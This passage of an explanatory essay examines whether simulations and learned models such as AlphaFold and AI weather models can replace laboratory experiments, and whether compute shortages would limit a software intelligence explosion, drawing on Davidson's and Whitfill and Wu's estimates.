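For larger systems, researchers usually leave electrons out. Molecular dynamics treats each atom as a ball that attracts or repels its neighbours according to fixed rules. The computer works out the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Ordinary versions of the method can't show chemical reactions, because the bonds between atoms can't break.

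The bacterium JCVI-syn3A is a good test of how much computing this would take, since it is about the simplest living thing there is. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by stripping a natural bacterium down to 493 genes. It measures about 400 nanometres across and takes around 105 minutes to grow and divide. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the whole cell and the water around it, representing more than six billion atoms.

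Atoms vibrate so fast that the simulation becomes unstable if its time steps are much longer than about 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating the cell's 105 minutes, or 6,300 seconds, therefore takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ steps.

The work per atom can only be estimated roughly. In water, an atom has about 400 others within one nanometre. Counting each pair once leaves 200 pairs per atom, and at about 50 arithmetic operations per pair, each atom needs about 10⁴ operations per step. The total is then

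(6 × 10⁹ atoms) × (3.2 × 10¹⁸ steps) × (10⁴ operations) ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

The largest published estimate for an AI training run, Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Simulating one division of a very simple bacterium would therefore take as much computing as 400,000 such training runs. Even if the figure of 10⁴ is several times too high or too low, the simulation would still take as much computing as many thousands of runs.

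Even with enough chips, the simulation would take a long time, because each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order. More chips can divide the atoms among them, but they must exchange results at every step, which takes time. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research designed for molecular dynamics, runs about a million steps per second for a small protein in water. At that speed, 3.2 × 10¹⁸ steps would take 100,000 years. Even if a future machine completed a step every nanosecond, in which light travels only 30 centimetres, the run would take 100 years, much longer than growing the bacterium.

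Researchers can avoid some of this waiting by starting many short runs from different points and combining them to estimate how fast a slow process goes. This works well for a protein that passes through a few recognisable shapes as it folds, but it is much harder for a dividing cell, in which thousands of processes depend on one another.

Actual simulations have covered much less. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics in atomistic model* describes a 2016 run that simulated 20 nanoseconds of activity among 103 million atoms, in a cube of bacterial cell contents 100 nanometres wide.

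Stevens and his colleagues reduced the computation by merging up to four heavy atoms, together with their hydrogens, into a single bead. That leaves 561 million beads and makes a simulation about a thousand times faster. They had built the starting structure but hadn't yet managed to run the simulation, because the standard software couldn't easily handle so many particles. They expected to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future. The cell takes about 63 million times as long as the upper figure to divide.

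The beads also reduce the total computation more than the waiting time, since much of the saving comes from having fewer particles to move. Such models often use steps of about 20 femtoseconds, ten times longer than for single atoms. At a million steps per second, simulating one cell division would still take 10,000 years. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a newer model, from February 2026, in which the cell has half its real diameter, and so an eighth of its volume, to make it easier to compute.

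### Simulating the whole cell without its atoms

*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, March 2026) reported a simulation of the same bacterium through its complete cell cycle, including metabolism, the copying of DNA, growth and division.

They could do this because their model doesn't follow atoms. An earlier model from the same laboratory, described in *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, divides the cell into cubes 8 nanometres wide. It tracks which molecules are in each cube and how likely they are to react or move to the next one. It leaves out the detailed physical forces between molecules, so it can cover minutes instead of microseconds.

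If a model leaves out the forces, its reaction rates must come from elsewhere, and many come from experiments. DNA copying is a simple example. Two sets of copying machinery start at the same point on the chromosome, which has 543,000 base pairs, and travel around it in opposite directions. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a follow-up study, uses a speed of 100 base pairs per second for each set. Copying then takes 543,000 / (2 × 100) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes, which agrees with the average of 50 runs of the whole-cell model. But that speed was based on measurements in a related bacterium, not on the physics of the copying machinery.

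Thornburg and colleagues also used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows. They repeatedly tested their simulations against experimental results and refined them, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

A model like this can still save work. Researchers can change one reaction and see the effect on the whole cell, which would be difficult in a laboratory. But the model's predictions become less reliable the further the simulated conditions are from those in which the rates were measured. A drug that changed the shape of the copying machinery, for example, would also change its speed, and the model couldn't predict by how much.

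### Chaos and missing measurements

More computing also can't make up for not knowing the starting conditions well enough. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the starting error is δ₀ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is δ₀e^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which happens at

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Each extra correct digit in the starting measurements makes δ₀ ten times smaller, which adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ, to the forecast. Suppose errors grow tenfold every week and a forecast is useless once the error is as large as the quantity itself. Measurements accurate to one part in a thousand then give a three-week forecast, and measurements a thousand times better give six weeks. A computer a thousand times faster does not extend the forecast if the measurements stay the same. In real weather, small disturbances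 grow faster than large ones, so each extra digit adds less time than the one before. Meteorologists put the practical limit for daily forecasts at about two weeks, whether they compute the weather from physics or use models trained on past records.

The motion of atoms in a liquid is chaotic too. If two simulations start with their atoms in almost identical positions, the atoms are typically in completely different places after much less than a nanosecond of simulated time. So even the 2 × 10³² FLOP simulation of the bacterium would produce one plausible history of its molecules, but wouldn't predict what the molecules in a particular cell will do.

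For most laboratory questions, a simulation only has to produce a plausible history, not the one that actually happens. A doctor wants to know how often a drug harms the liver. That frequency is an average over many molecular histories, and averages can be predictable even when individual histories aren't. Chaos is therefore a less serious obstacle in medicine or materials science than in forecasting the weather on a given day.

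Missing facts are a bigger problem. The laws of physics determine how a system changes, but someone still has to find out what state it is in. In titotal's example, even a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation wouldn't give the band gap of a block of silicon unless someone had measured the block's temperature, its impurities and whether its atoms form a regular crystal. titotal also imagines an AI that has to guess a password and learns from a note that it is the name of a man's first cat. However much computing the AI has, it can't work out the name from what it knows about the man, because a stranger named the cat decades ago.

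Biology has many such gaps. When Stevens and colleagues built their model, nobody knew what 91 of the bacterium's genes did or where in the cell 66 of its 452 proteins belonged. They took protein counts from measurements and had to leave out almost half of the small molecules. A human liver cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and livers differ from one patient to another. A superintelligence would probably choose its measurements better than people do and need fewer, but it would still have to measure a patient's genome rather than calculate it.

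### Better approximations and far more hardware

People who expect simulation to replace most experiments can accept nearly all of this. They point out that scientists already know the relevant laws and do experiments largely because today's simulations are too slow or inaccurate. A very capable AI could write better simulations and run them on much more hardware.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. It also estimates that solar power captured on Earth could run about 100,000 times as much computing hardware as the world has now. Together, these increases would give 10¹¹ times today's computing, though the paper is described as a rough research note.

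This would greatly reduce the energy needed to simulate the bacterium. Today's chips do roughly 10¹³ operations per joule, according to Davidson and his colleagues, so the run would take 2 × 10¹⁹ joules, more electricity than the United States uses in a year. With chips a million times more efficient, it would take about as much as 500 American homes use in a year. But the steps must run one after another, and using more chips or more efficient ones wouldn't make them go any faster, so the run could still take centuries.

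More hardware helps even less with exact quantum simulation, because each added two-state particle doubles the hardware required. If an ordinary computer can simulate 50 such particles today, one with 10¹¹ (about 2³⁷) times the hardware could simulate 87.

The case for simulation therefore depends mainly on better approximations, and past ones give some reason for optimism. With density functional theory, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons instead of exponentially, because most of the information in the full list of amplitudes turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaFold, which learned from known protein structures, predicts shapes that would take far too long to compute from physics. The mathematical results about hard problems also leave room for shortcuts, because they usually concern the hardest cases, and the case a chemist cares about may be easy.

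An AI could also design things that are easy to predict. If it knows the energy needed to break a bond only to within 5%, it can design a tool that applies 10% more than the expected amount. Engineers have long used safety margins this way. This works for machines, where the designer can choose the parts, but not for organs such as the liver, which nobody can redesign to make them easier to simulate.

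titotal's answer is that intelligence can't change mathematics. For any given amount of computing, there is a limit to how accurate an answer can be, and a superintelligence would face the same limit as anyone else. That is true, but nobody knows where the limit is for most useful problems. Human physicists have worked on band gaps for decades with only partial success, which suggests that the problem is hard. It is weaker evidence about what a much better mathematician could do.

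A new approximation also has to be tested before anyone can rely on it. For small molecules, an AI could compare it with slow but nearly exact calculations, without laboratory experiments. No such calculation is possible for a liver cell, so the AI would have to compare its predictions with measurements of real cells. If the predictions matched the measurements for a few hundred drugs, the AI could probably skip most of the cell experiments for the next thousand, at least for drugs that work in similar ways.

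## Can simulators learned from data replace experiments?

Computing a system's behaviour from physical laws costs too much for most of biology, but a computer can also learn the behaviour from examples. A learned simulator predicts what a system will do from records of what similar systems have done. Its designers collect n recorded cases, each with a starting condition x and an observed outcome y. They then adjust the model's parameters, θ, to make the average error as small as they can:

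(1/n) × Σ [f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ]²,

where f_θ(x) is the model's prediction. Training may take weeks on many chips, but each prediction afterwards is cheap. By comparison, molecular dynamics would need 5 × 10¹¹ steps, or about six days at a million steps per second, to follow a protein that folds in a millisecond. A learned simulator can skip the folding and produce the final shape in minutes.

The training error is summed only over recorded cases, so training doesn't correct the model's predictions for very different ones. Suppose someone times a pendulum for swings of up to 10 degrees to each side, with a stopwatch accurate to 0.5%. Over that range the period changes by only 0.2%, so a model trained on these records would probably predict the same period for every swing. But the true period is 18% longer at 90 degrees, and Newton's laws predict it correctly there as well as at 10 degrees.

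### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

The best example of a learned simulator replacing experiments is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up. Finding its shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that largely solved the problem for single proteins. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. It also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so mutations that occur together are clues to the shape.

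AlphaFold was tested blind in CASP, a contest held every two years whose organisers ask for predictions of protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In 2020, its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold's training data were expensive. *Impact*, from RCSB PDB, the archive's American data centre, assumes $100,000 per structure, which puts the cost of replacing more than 200,000 structures above $20 billion. A more recent RCSB PDB estimate is above $23 billion. AlphaFold's public database offers over 200 million predictions, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*, or about 2,000 for each protein whose structure was known. At $100,000 each, determining 200 million structures by experiment would cost $20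 trillion, though nobody would have paid for most of them.

AlphaFold and its successors do worse on questions with fewer examples in the archive. For example, drug designers want to know how a small molecule sits in a protein's pocket. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 protein–molecule pairs published after the models' training data ended. The models were right less often on pairs that were less similar to those in the training data. A newer model, Boltz-2, was trained on more than 25,000 additional entries. More of the test pairs therefore resembled its training data, but it did no better on the pairs that didn't.

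*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports a more favourable result for Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. Although many of the small molecules were unlike those in its training data, AlphaFold 3 placed the centre of the molecule within 2.5 ångströms of the right position in 94% of cases, compared with 83% for a conventional program. The two results are compatible, because Škrinjar and colleagues also found that the models usually identify the right pocket and then go wrong over how the molecule lies in it. Mac1 was also familiar, since researchers had already published many structures of it with other molecules attached.

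Proteins that switch between two shapes are another weak point. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports a test that generated about 300,000 structures for 92 such proteins. The AlphaFold methods succeeded for 35% of them, although both shapes were in the training data. They succeeded for one of seven proteins outside the training data.

### Weather

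AI weather models have had even more data to learn from. Most of them use ERA5, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' hourly record of the world's weather since 1940. Because measurements are sparse over the oceans and high in the atmosphere, the centre fills the gaps with a physical model. The model makes a short forecast, the centre corrects it with measurements from stations, balloons, ships and satellites, and the next forecast starts from the result. The AI models therefore learn partly from physical simulations, though they later outperform them.

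GraphCast learned from 39 years of this record. It could forecast ten days ahead in under a minute on one chip, and in 2023 its makers reported that it beat the centre's leading physical forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a newer model, FourCastNet 3, which produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. This speed lets forecasters run many more possible futures, but the two-week limit on forecasting individual days remains.

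In 2025, researchers led by Y. Qiang Sun at the University of Chicago tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained an earlier version of FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The retrained model failed to forecast category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When the researchers removed strong storms from the data for only one ocean, the model could still forecast some there, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Climate models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stanford HAI notes that AI has made less progress in climate modeling because the climate decades from now will lie outside any existing training data.

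These models mostly replace physical simulation, not measurement. A forecast still has to start from today's weather, so the satellites and balloons remain necessary.

### Predicted crystals

Some learned simulators are trained on calculations instead of measurements. Stanford HAI lists a 2025 dataset, OMol25, with over 100 million results from density functional theory. A model trained on them can imitate the calculations with a fraction of the computation, but it also reproduces their errors.

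Google DeepMind used this approach in GNoME, a search for new crystals that it published in November 2023. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. GNoME started with about 69,000 crystals from an existing database. It proposed new ones, and DeepMind checked the most promising with density functional theory and added the results to the training data. After several rounds, the share of checked candidates that were stable had risen from under 6% to over 80%, so finding each stable crystal took about 1.25 calculations instead of 17 or more. The search produced 2.2 million new structures, of which DeepMind listed about 380,000 as the most stable.

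Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, disputed how much of this was discovery. They examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

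Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. The calculations assign each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often mix at random. An apparently new compound may therefore be an ordered version of a known one. This seems to have happened with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs materials with chosen properties. Microsoft's partners made one of its designs, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals against a target of 200. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that it was the same as a disordered compound that researchers had reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

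The measured saving from GNoME is also in calculations, not laboratory work. GNoME doesn't provide recipes for making the crystals it predicts, and robotic laboratories such as Berkeley's A-Lab still have to try to make them one by one.

### Virtual cells

Whether a drug harms the liver depends on how cells respond to it. "Virtual cell" models try to predict how cells respond to changes like this. They learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells, whereas the whole-cell simulation of a minimal bacterium tracks molecules as they move and react. Researchers test virtual cell models by turning a gene up or down with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, measuring how the activity of the other genes changes, and comparing the result with the prediction.

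Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven AI models this way. Their data came from human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. As a comparison, the researchers used a formula that simply adds the two separate effects:

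ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control),

where each y is a list of gene activities on a logarithmic scale. The formula can't represent any interaction between the genes and uses no data on pairs. It still had a smaller error than every one of the seven models.

The researchers also tested some of the models on genes that nobody had altered in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that every gene would have the average effect. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped very little. Models apparently need data on past interventions to predict the effects of new ones, and Stanford HAI reports that such data are still scarce compared with DNA sequences.

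Other groups found much the same, including Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer, who reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. But the result depends somewhat on how researchers score the predictions. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, cites newer measures on which the AI models do better and concludes that "the jury is still out".

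The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, runs an annual prediction contest. For 2025 it measured about 300,000 human stem cells after silencing 300 genes, and more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of the effects. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average error per gene, though they had improved at distinguishing the effects of different genes. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics because AI alone hadn't consistently outperformed the statistics.

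The 2026 contest was harder and closer to what a replacement for experiments would have to do. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict responses in six types of cell without any examples of how those cells respond to anything. The sequencing company Illumina came first, with a score of 0.4399 according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). According to that report's headline, the top seven all used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina credits a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 types of cell. First place shows only that Illumina's predictions were closer than anyone else's, though its press release calls them highly accurate. If the atlas made the difference, Illumina's predictions for the six types of cell depended on experiments already done on many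 others.

### Chess, cars and rockets

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued more generally in late 2023 that people must collect real-world data before they can build a realistic simulation, and that simulation can't replace this step. He was answering a reader, Isaac King, who thought AI could master the physical world the way DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, by practising against itself.

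In a comment on Understanding AI, King argued that physics, like chess, is a game with fixed rules. Physics has vastly more possible moves, but chess already has too many to search completely, and AlphaZero succeeded by learning which ones were worth considering. He suggested that an AI could likewise learn to predict the results of physics and chemistry experiments without calculating what every particle does.

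Lee replied that a computer playing chess is playing the real game. A simulated car or rocket is a simplified copy, and its designers must know which details they can safely leave out. Neglecting a detail such as fuel sloshing in a tank can cause a rocket to crash. Engineers who already knew about every such detail could avoid these mistakes when designing the rocket itself.

Another commenter objected that nobody builds skyscrapers by watching prototypes fall down, because engineers simulate a new design and get it right the first time. This is a good argument that not every new object needs a full-scale trial. But structural engineers have more than a century of measurements on steel and concrete, and they still test scale models of the tallest towers in wind tunnels. In a later reply on Understanding AI, a commenter who appears to be King agreed that a superintelligence would need outside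 data for its simulations. He thought he and Lee disagreed mainly about how much better than human simulations a superintelligence's simulations could be.

A later rocket failure supports Lee's argument. SpaceX lost the upper stage of its Starship rocket in January 2025, on the seventh test flight. The company traced the probable cause to vibrations several times stronger than those in its ground tests, which put extra stress on the propulsion system and led to leaks and fires.

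Waymo, the driverless taxi company, gives more mixed evidence. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee accepted that the simulated miles were useful, but thought they hadn't made the software a superhuman driver, and noted that it didn't yet carry passengers on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. By the end of September 2025, its cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Lee's assessment is therefore out of date on safety. His argument about data is harder to judge, because Waymo also collected far more real miles over the same period.

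The cars' remaining mistakes fit his account better. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but so many sent remote staff requests for confirmation at once that the answers came late. A simulator could easily have included a citywide blackout with the whole fleet on the road, if someone had thought of it.

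Waymo's newer simulator, announced in February 2026, may help with this. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a wide range of video, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. This gives King's idea some support, since general knowledge of the world can fill gaps in the driving data, although that knowledge still comes from recordings.

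In robotics, the value of simulation depends on the task. Lee's example was a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to turn a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The researchers didn't know the exact friction and weights involved, so they varied these at random in the simulation until the hand could cope with almost any combination. It solved the hardest scrambles in only 20% of attempts. Robots now commonly learn to walk in much the same way. In January 2026, the American company Figure presented a humanoid that had learned to balance and move in simulation, guided by more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Cloth, cables and food are much harder to simulate than a leg on a floor, so companies still record real robots or people handling them. Generalist AI said in November 2025 that its model had learned from 270,000 hours of real manipulation.

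### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Simulation has replaced full-scale tests in one field, nuclear weapons. The United States stopped test explosions in September 1992, and its laboratories have since had to certify the stockpile without them. They simulate the explosions on computers such as El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024.

These programs start from physical laws, but they also rely on the results of 1,054 American tests. Scientists can't compute every part of an explosion accurately, so they adjust the uncertain quantities until the simulation reproduces the old tests' measurements. They also still run smaller experiments. In Nevada they compress plutonium with explosives without letting a self-sustaining chain reaction start, and at Los Alamos they take X-ray images of mock weapons as they implode. The laboratories mostly need to know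 only whether a tested design still works after decades of ageing, and the planned W93 warhead draws on nuclear designs the United States has already tested.

The same laboratories had less success when they moved further from their data. The National Ignition Facility in California, which cost about $3.5 billion, fires lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen to make it fuse. Simulations suggested that by 2012 the fusion could produce more energy than the lasers delivered. Some of the world's best physicists, using some of the best computers, were working on a problem close to the one they knew, but they didn't reach that goal until December 2022, after learning from many failed shots what the simulations had left out.

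### How many experiments does a simulator save?

Learned simulators get far more out of existing data. AlphaFold, for example, has made 2,000 predictions for every known structure. That ratio doesn't measure how many experiments they save, because most of the predictions answer questions that nobody would have paid to investigate. The number of experiments can even rise. Laboratories deposited more than 20,000 new structures in the Protein Data Bank in 2025, a record that CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2026) attributes partly to AI tools. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which DeepMind cited that year, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. These researchers may have been more productive to begin with, but a good prediction also makes experiments easier to interpret and suggests new ones.

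The number of experiments needed to answer one question is a more useful measure for the speed of progress. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 works, and a simulator can pick out a group in which one in five works. The laboratory then needs about five tests per success instead of 100. If the tests run one after another, the 8 months of experiments in the earlier 12-month project shrink to 0.4 months. With instant thinking, the whole project would go 30 times faster, compared with 1.5 times without the simulator. But if the laboratory was already testing all 100 candidates at the same time, and each test takes 8 months, the simulator saves 95 tests but no time.

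## How far does the need for computing experiments hold back AI research itself?

An AI experiment is usually a training run. Suppose a researcher thinks a model would learn faster if its training text came in a different order. She trains two small models that differ only in that order, gives them the same tests and compares the scores. If the new order helps, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

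The computing an experiment needs rises quickly with its size. A leading model takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and an Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. An experiment using 1% of the full training computation would therefore occupy 10,000 of these chips for two weeks. The same amount of computing could run 10,000 experiments that each use a millionth of the full computation, and each of those would occupy eight chips for less than two days.

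AI companies also need chips to serve customers, to train the models they release and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training runs of its products. The other 90% went to experiments in a broad sense, meaning any training that didn't feed directly into a public product. Chinese companies seem to have similar ratios. The world's AI computing capacity roughly triples each year, so an explosion that lasted only a few months would have to rely mostly on chips already installed.

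### How much of the research AI already does

AI now does much of the AI research work that people used to do. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

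The companies measured all of this themselves. For the 26% figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Its own models did the rating, according to its September 2026 post on the measurements, and it hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Anthropic's staff also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

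None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to test it on.

### The economist's objection

People who doubt a software intelligence explosion is possible say researchers can't tell which ideas work without trying them, and trying them takes compute. Better planning can save some of that compute, but once every experiment is as efficient as possible, extra researchers add little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

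In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson quantifies this worry before arguing against it. He uses the production function from the first section and gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute is fixed, AI software can improve at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today, however many researchers there are and however clever they are. For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace.

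Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. The Epoch AI blog post that made the objection used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6.

A company could get close to the lower ceilings with the chips it already has. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one set of tests, models used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for the uncertainty. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that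 no chips are left for customers. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, 20 million would be a 10,000-fold increase in cognitive labour. The formula then gives a speedup of 2 for ρ = −1, 5 for ρ = −0.4, 15 for ρ = −0.2, and 100 for ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling.

### Davidson's answers

Davidson thinks these estimates of ρ are weak evidence about AI research. ρ is hard to estimate in any industry, and the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula across such a range.

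Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over the long run, economies behave more as if ρ were close to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. That can take an industry decades, but Davidson thinks AIs could reorganise their own research in days or weeks. In an extreme case, they could work through the arithmetic of a neural network themselves instead of running the experiment. As he says, this wouldn't be practical, and since the AIs also run on chips, it would use far more compute than it saved.

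The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as its best employees instead of its median ones. Their median answer was six times. These are only eight opinions, but if they are roughly right, replacing average researchers with excellent human ones would already achieve the maximum speed-up that the manufacturing estimate implies for unlimited labour.

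Davidson finds a ceiling on the speedup below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He reached this view by asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking. They could design experiments better, stop failing ones early, optimise every piece of code and run experiments at smaller sizes, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. This approach is reasonable, but it derives ρ from a guess about the speedup, when ρ was supposed to be used to predict the speedup. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

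He also argues that researchers need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on heavy computing. They might improve the tools around an existing model, for example, or have models generate better training data. The objection holds only if a shortage of compute blocks every route. But a route that needs little compute could stop producing improvements long before it led to superintelligence.

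Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute hardly slows the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as effective training compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the software's efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

Another argument against strong complementarity, mentioned in the first section, is that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed enormously, so one of them should have become a bottleneck by now. A sceptic could reply that one of them already has, and that AI would have improved even faster with more of it. But companies' spending suggests that the shortage isn't acute. They would have little reason to pay researchers so much if compute were so scarce that extra researchers added almost nothing,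 or to buy so many chips if researchers were the scarce input. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, so companies evidently value both. The balance could be very different, though, with 10,000 times as much labour.

### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Davidson's most important counterargument is that AI research needs experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models to a given level of ability and run twice as many AI researchers. The number of experiments and the number of researchers can therefore both grow while the stock of chips stays fixed.

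The sceptic answers that only experiments near the size of the leading models are informative. As software improves, the leading models improve too, and so do the models researchers need to train to learn anything new. The number of useful experiments therefore stays the same.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both views in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which despite its title is a separate work from Davidson's. They studied how four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, divided their research between people and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period compared with researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. If companies minimise their costs,

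ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ, the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's own models. Computing had become cheaper, but the leading models had grown so much that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments increases too.

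They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Data | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say the results are qualitatively similar in every case. But the 0.89 estimate is below 1, so with that version of the prices, labour and compute would be slight complements even without the adjustment for model size.

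Whitfill and Wu's data on compute are also weak. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two ratios may not count the same things, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a 27-fold gap. A constant ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. In a paper with Cunningham and others, they call the findings inconclusive.

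The algebra shows why the choice between the two views matters so much. Whitfill and Wu assume that software efficiency, A, grows according to

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ,

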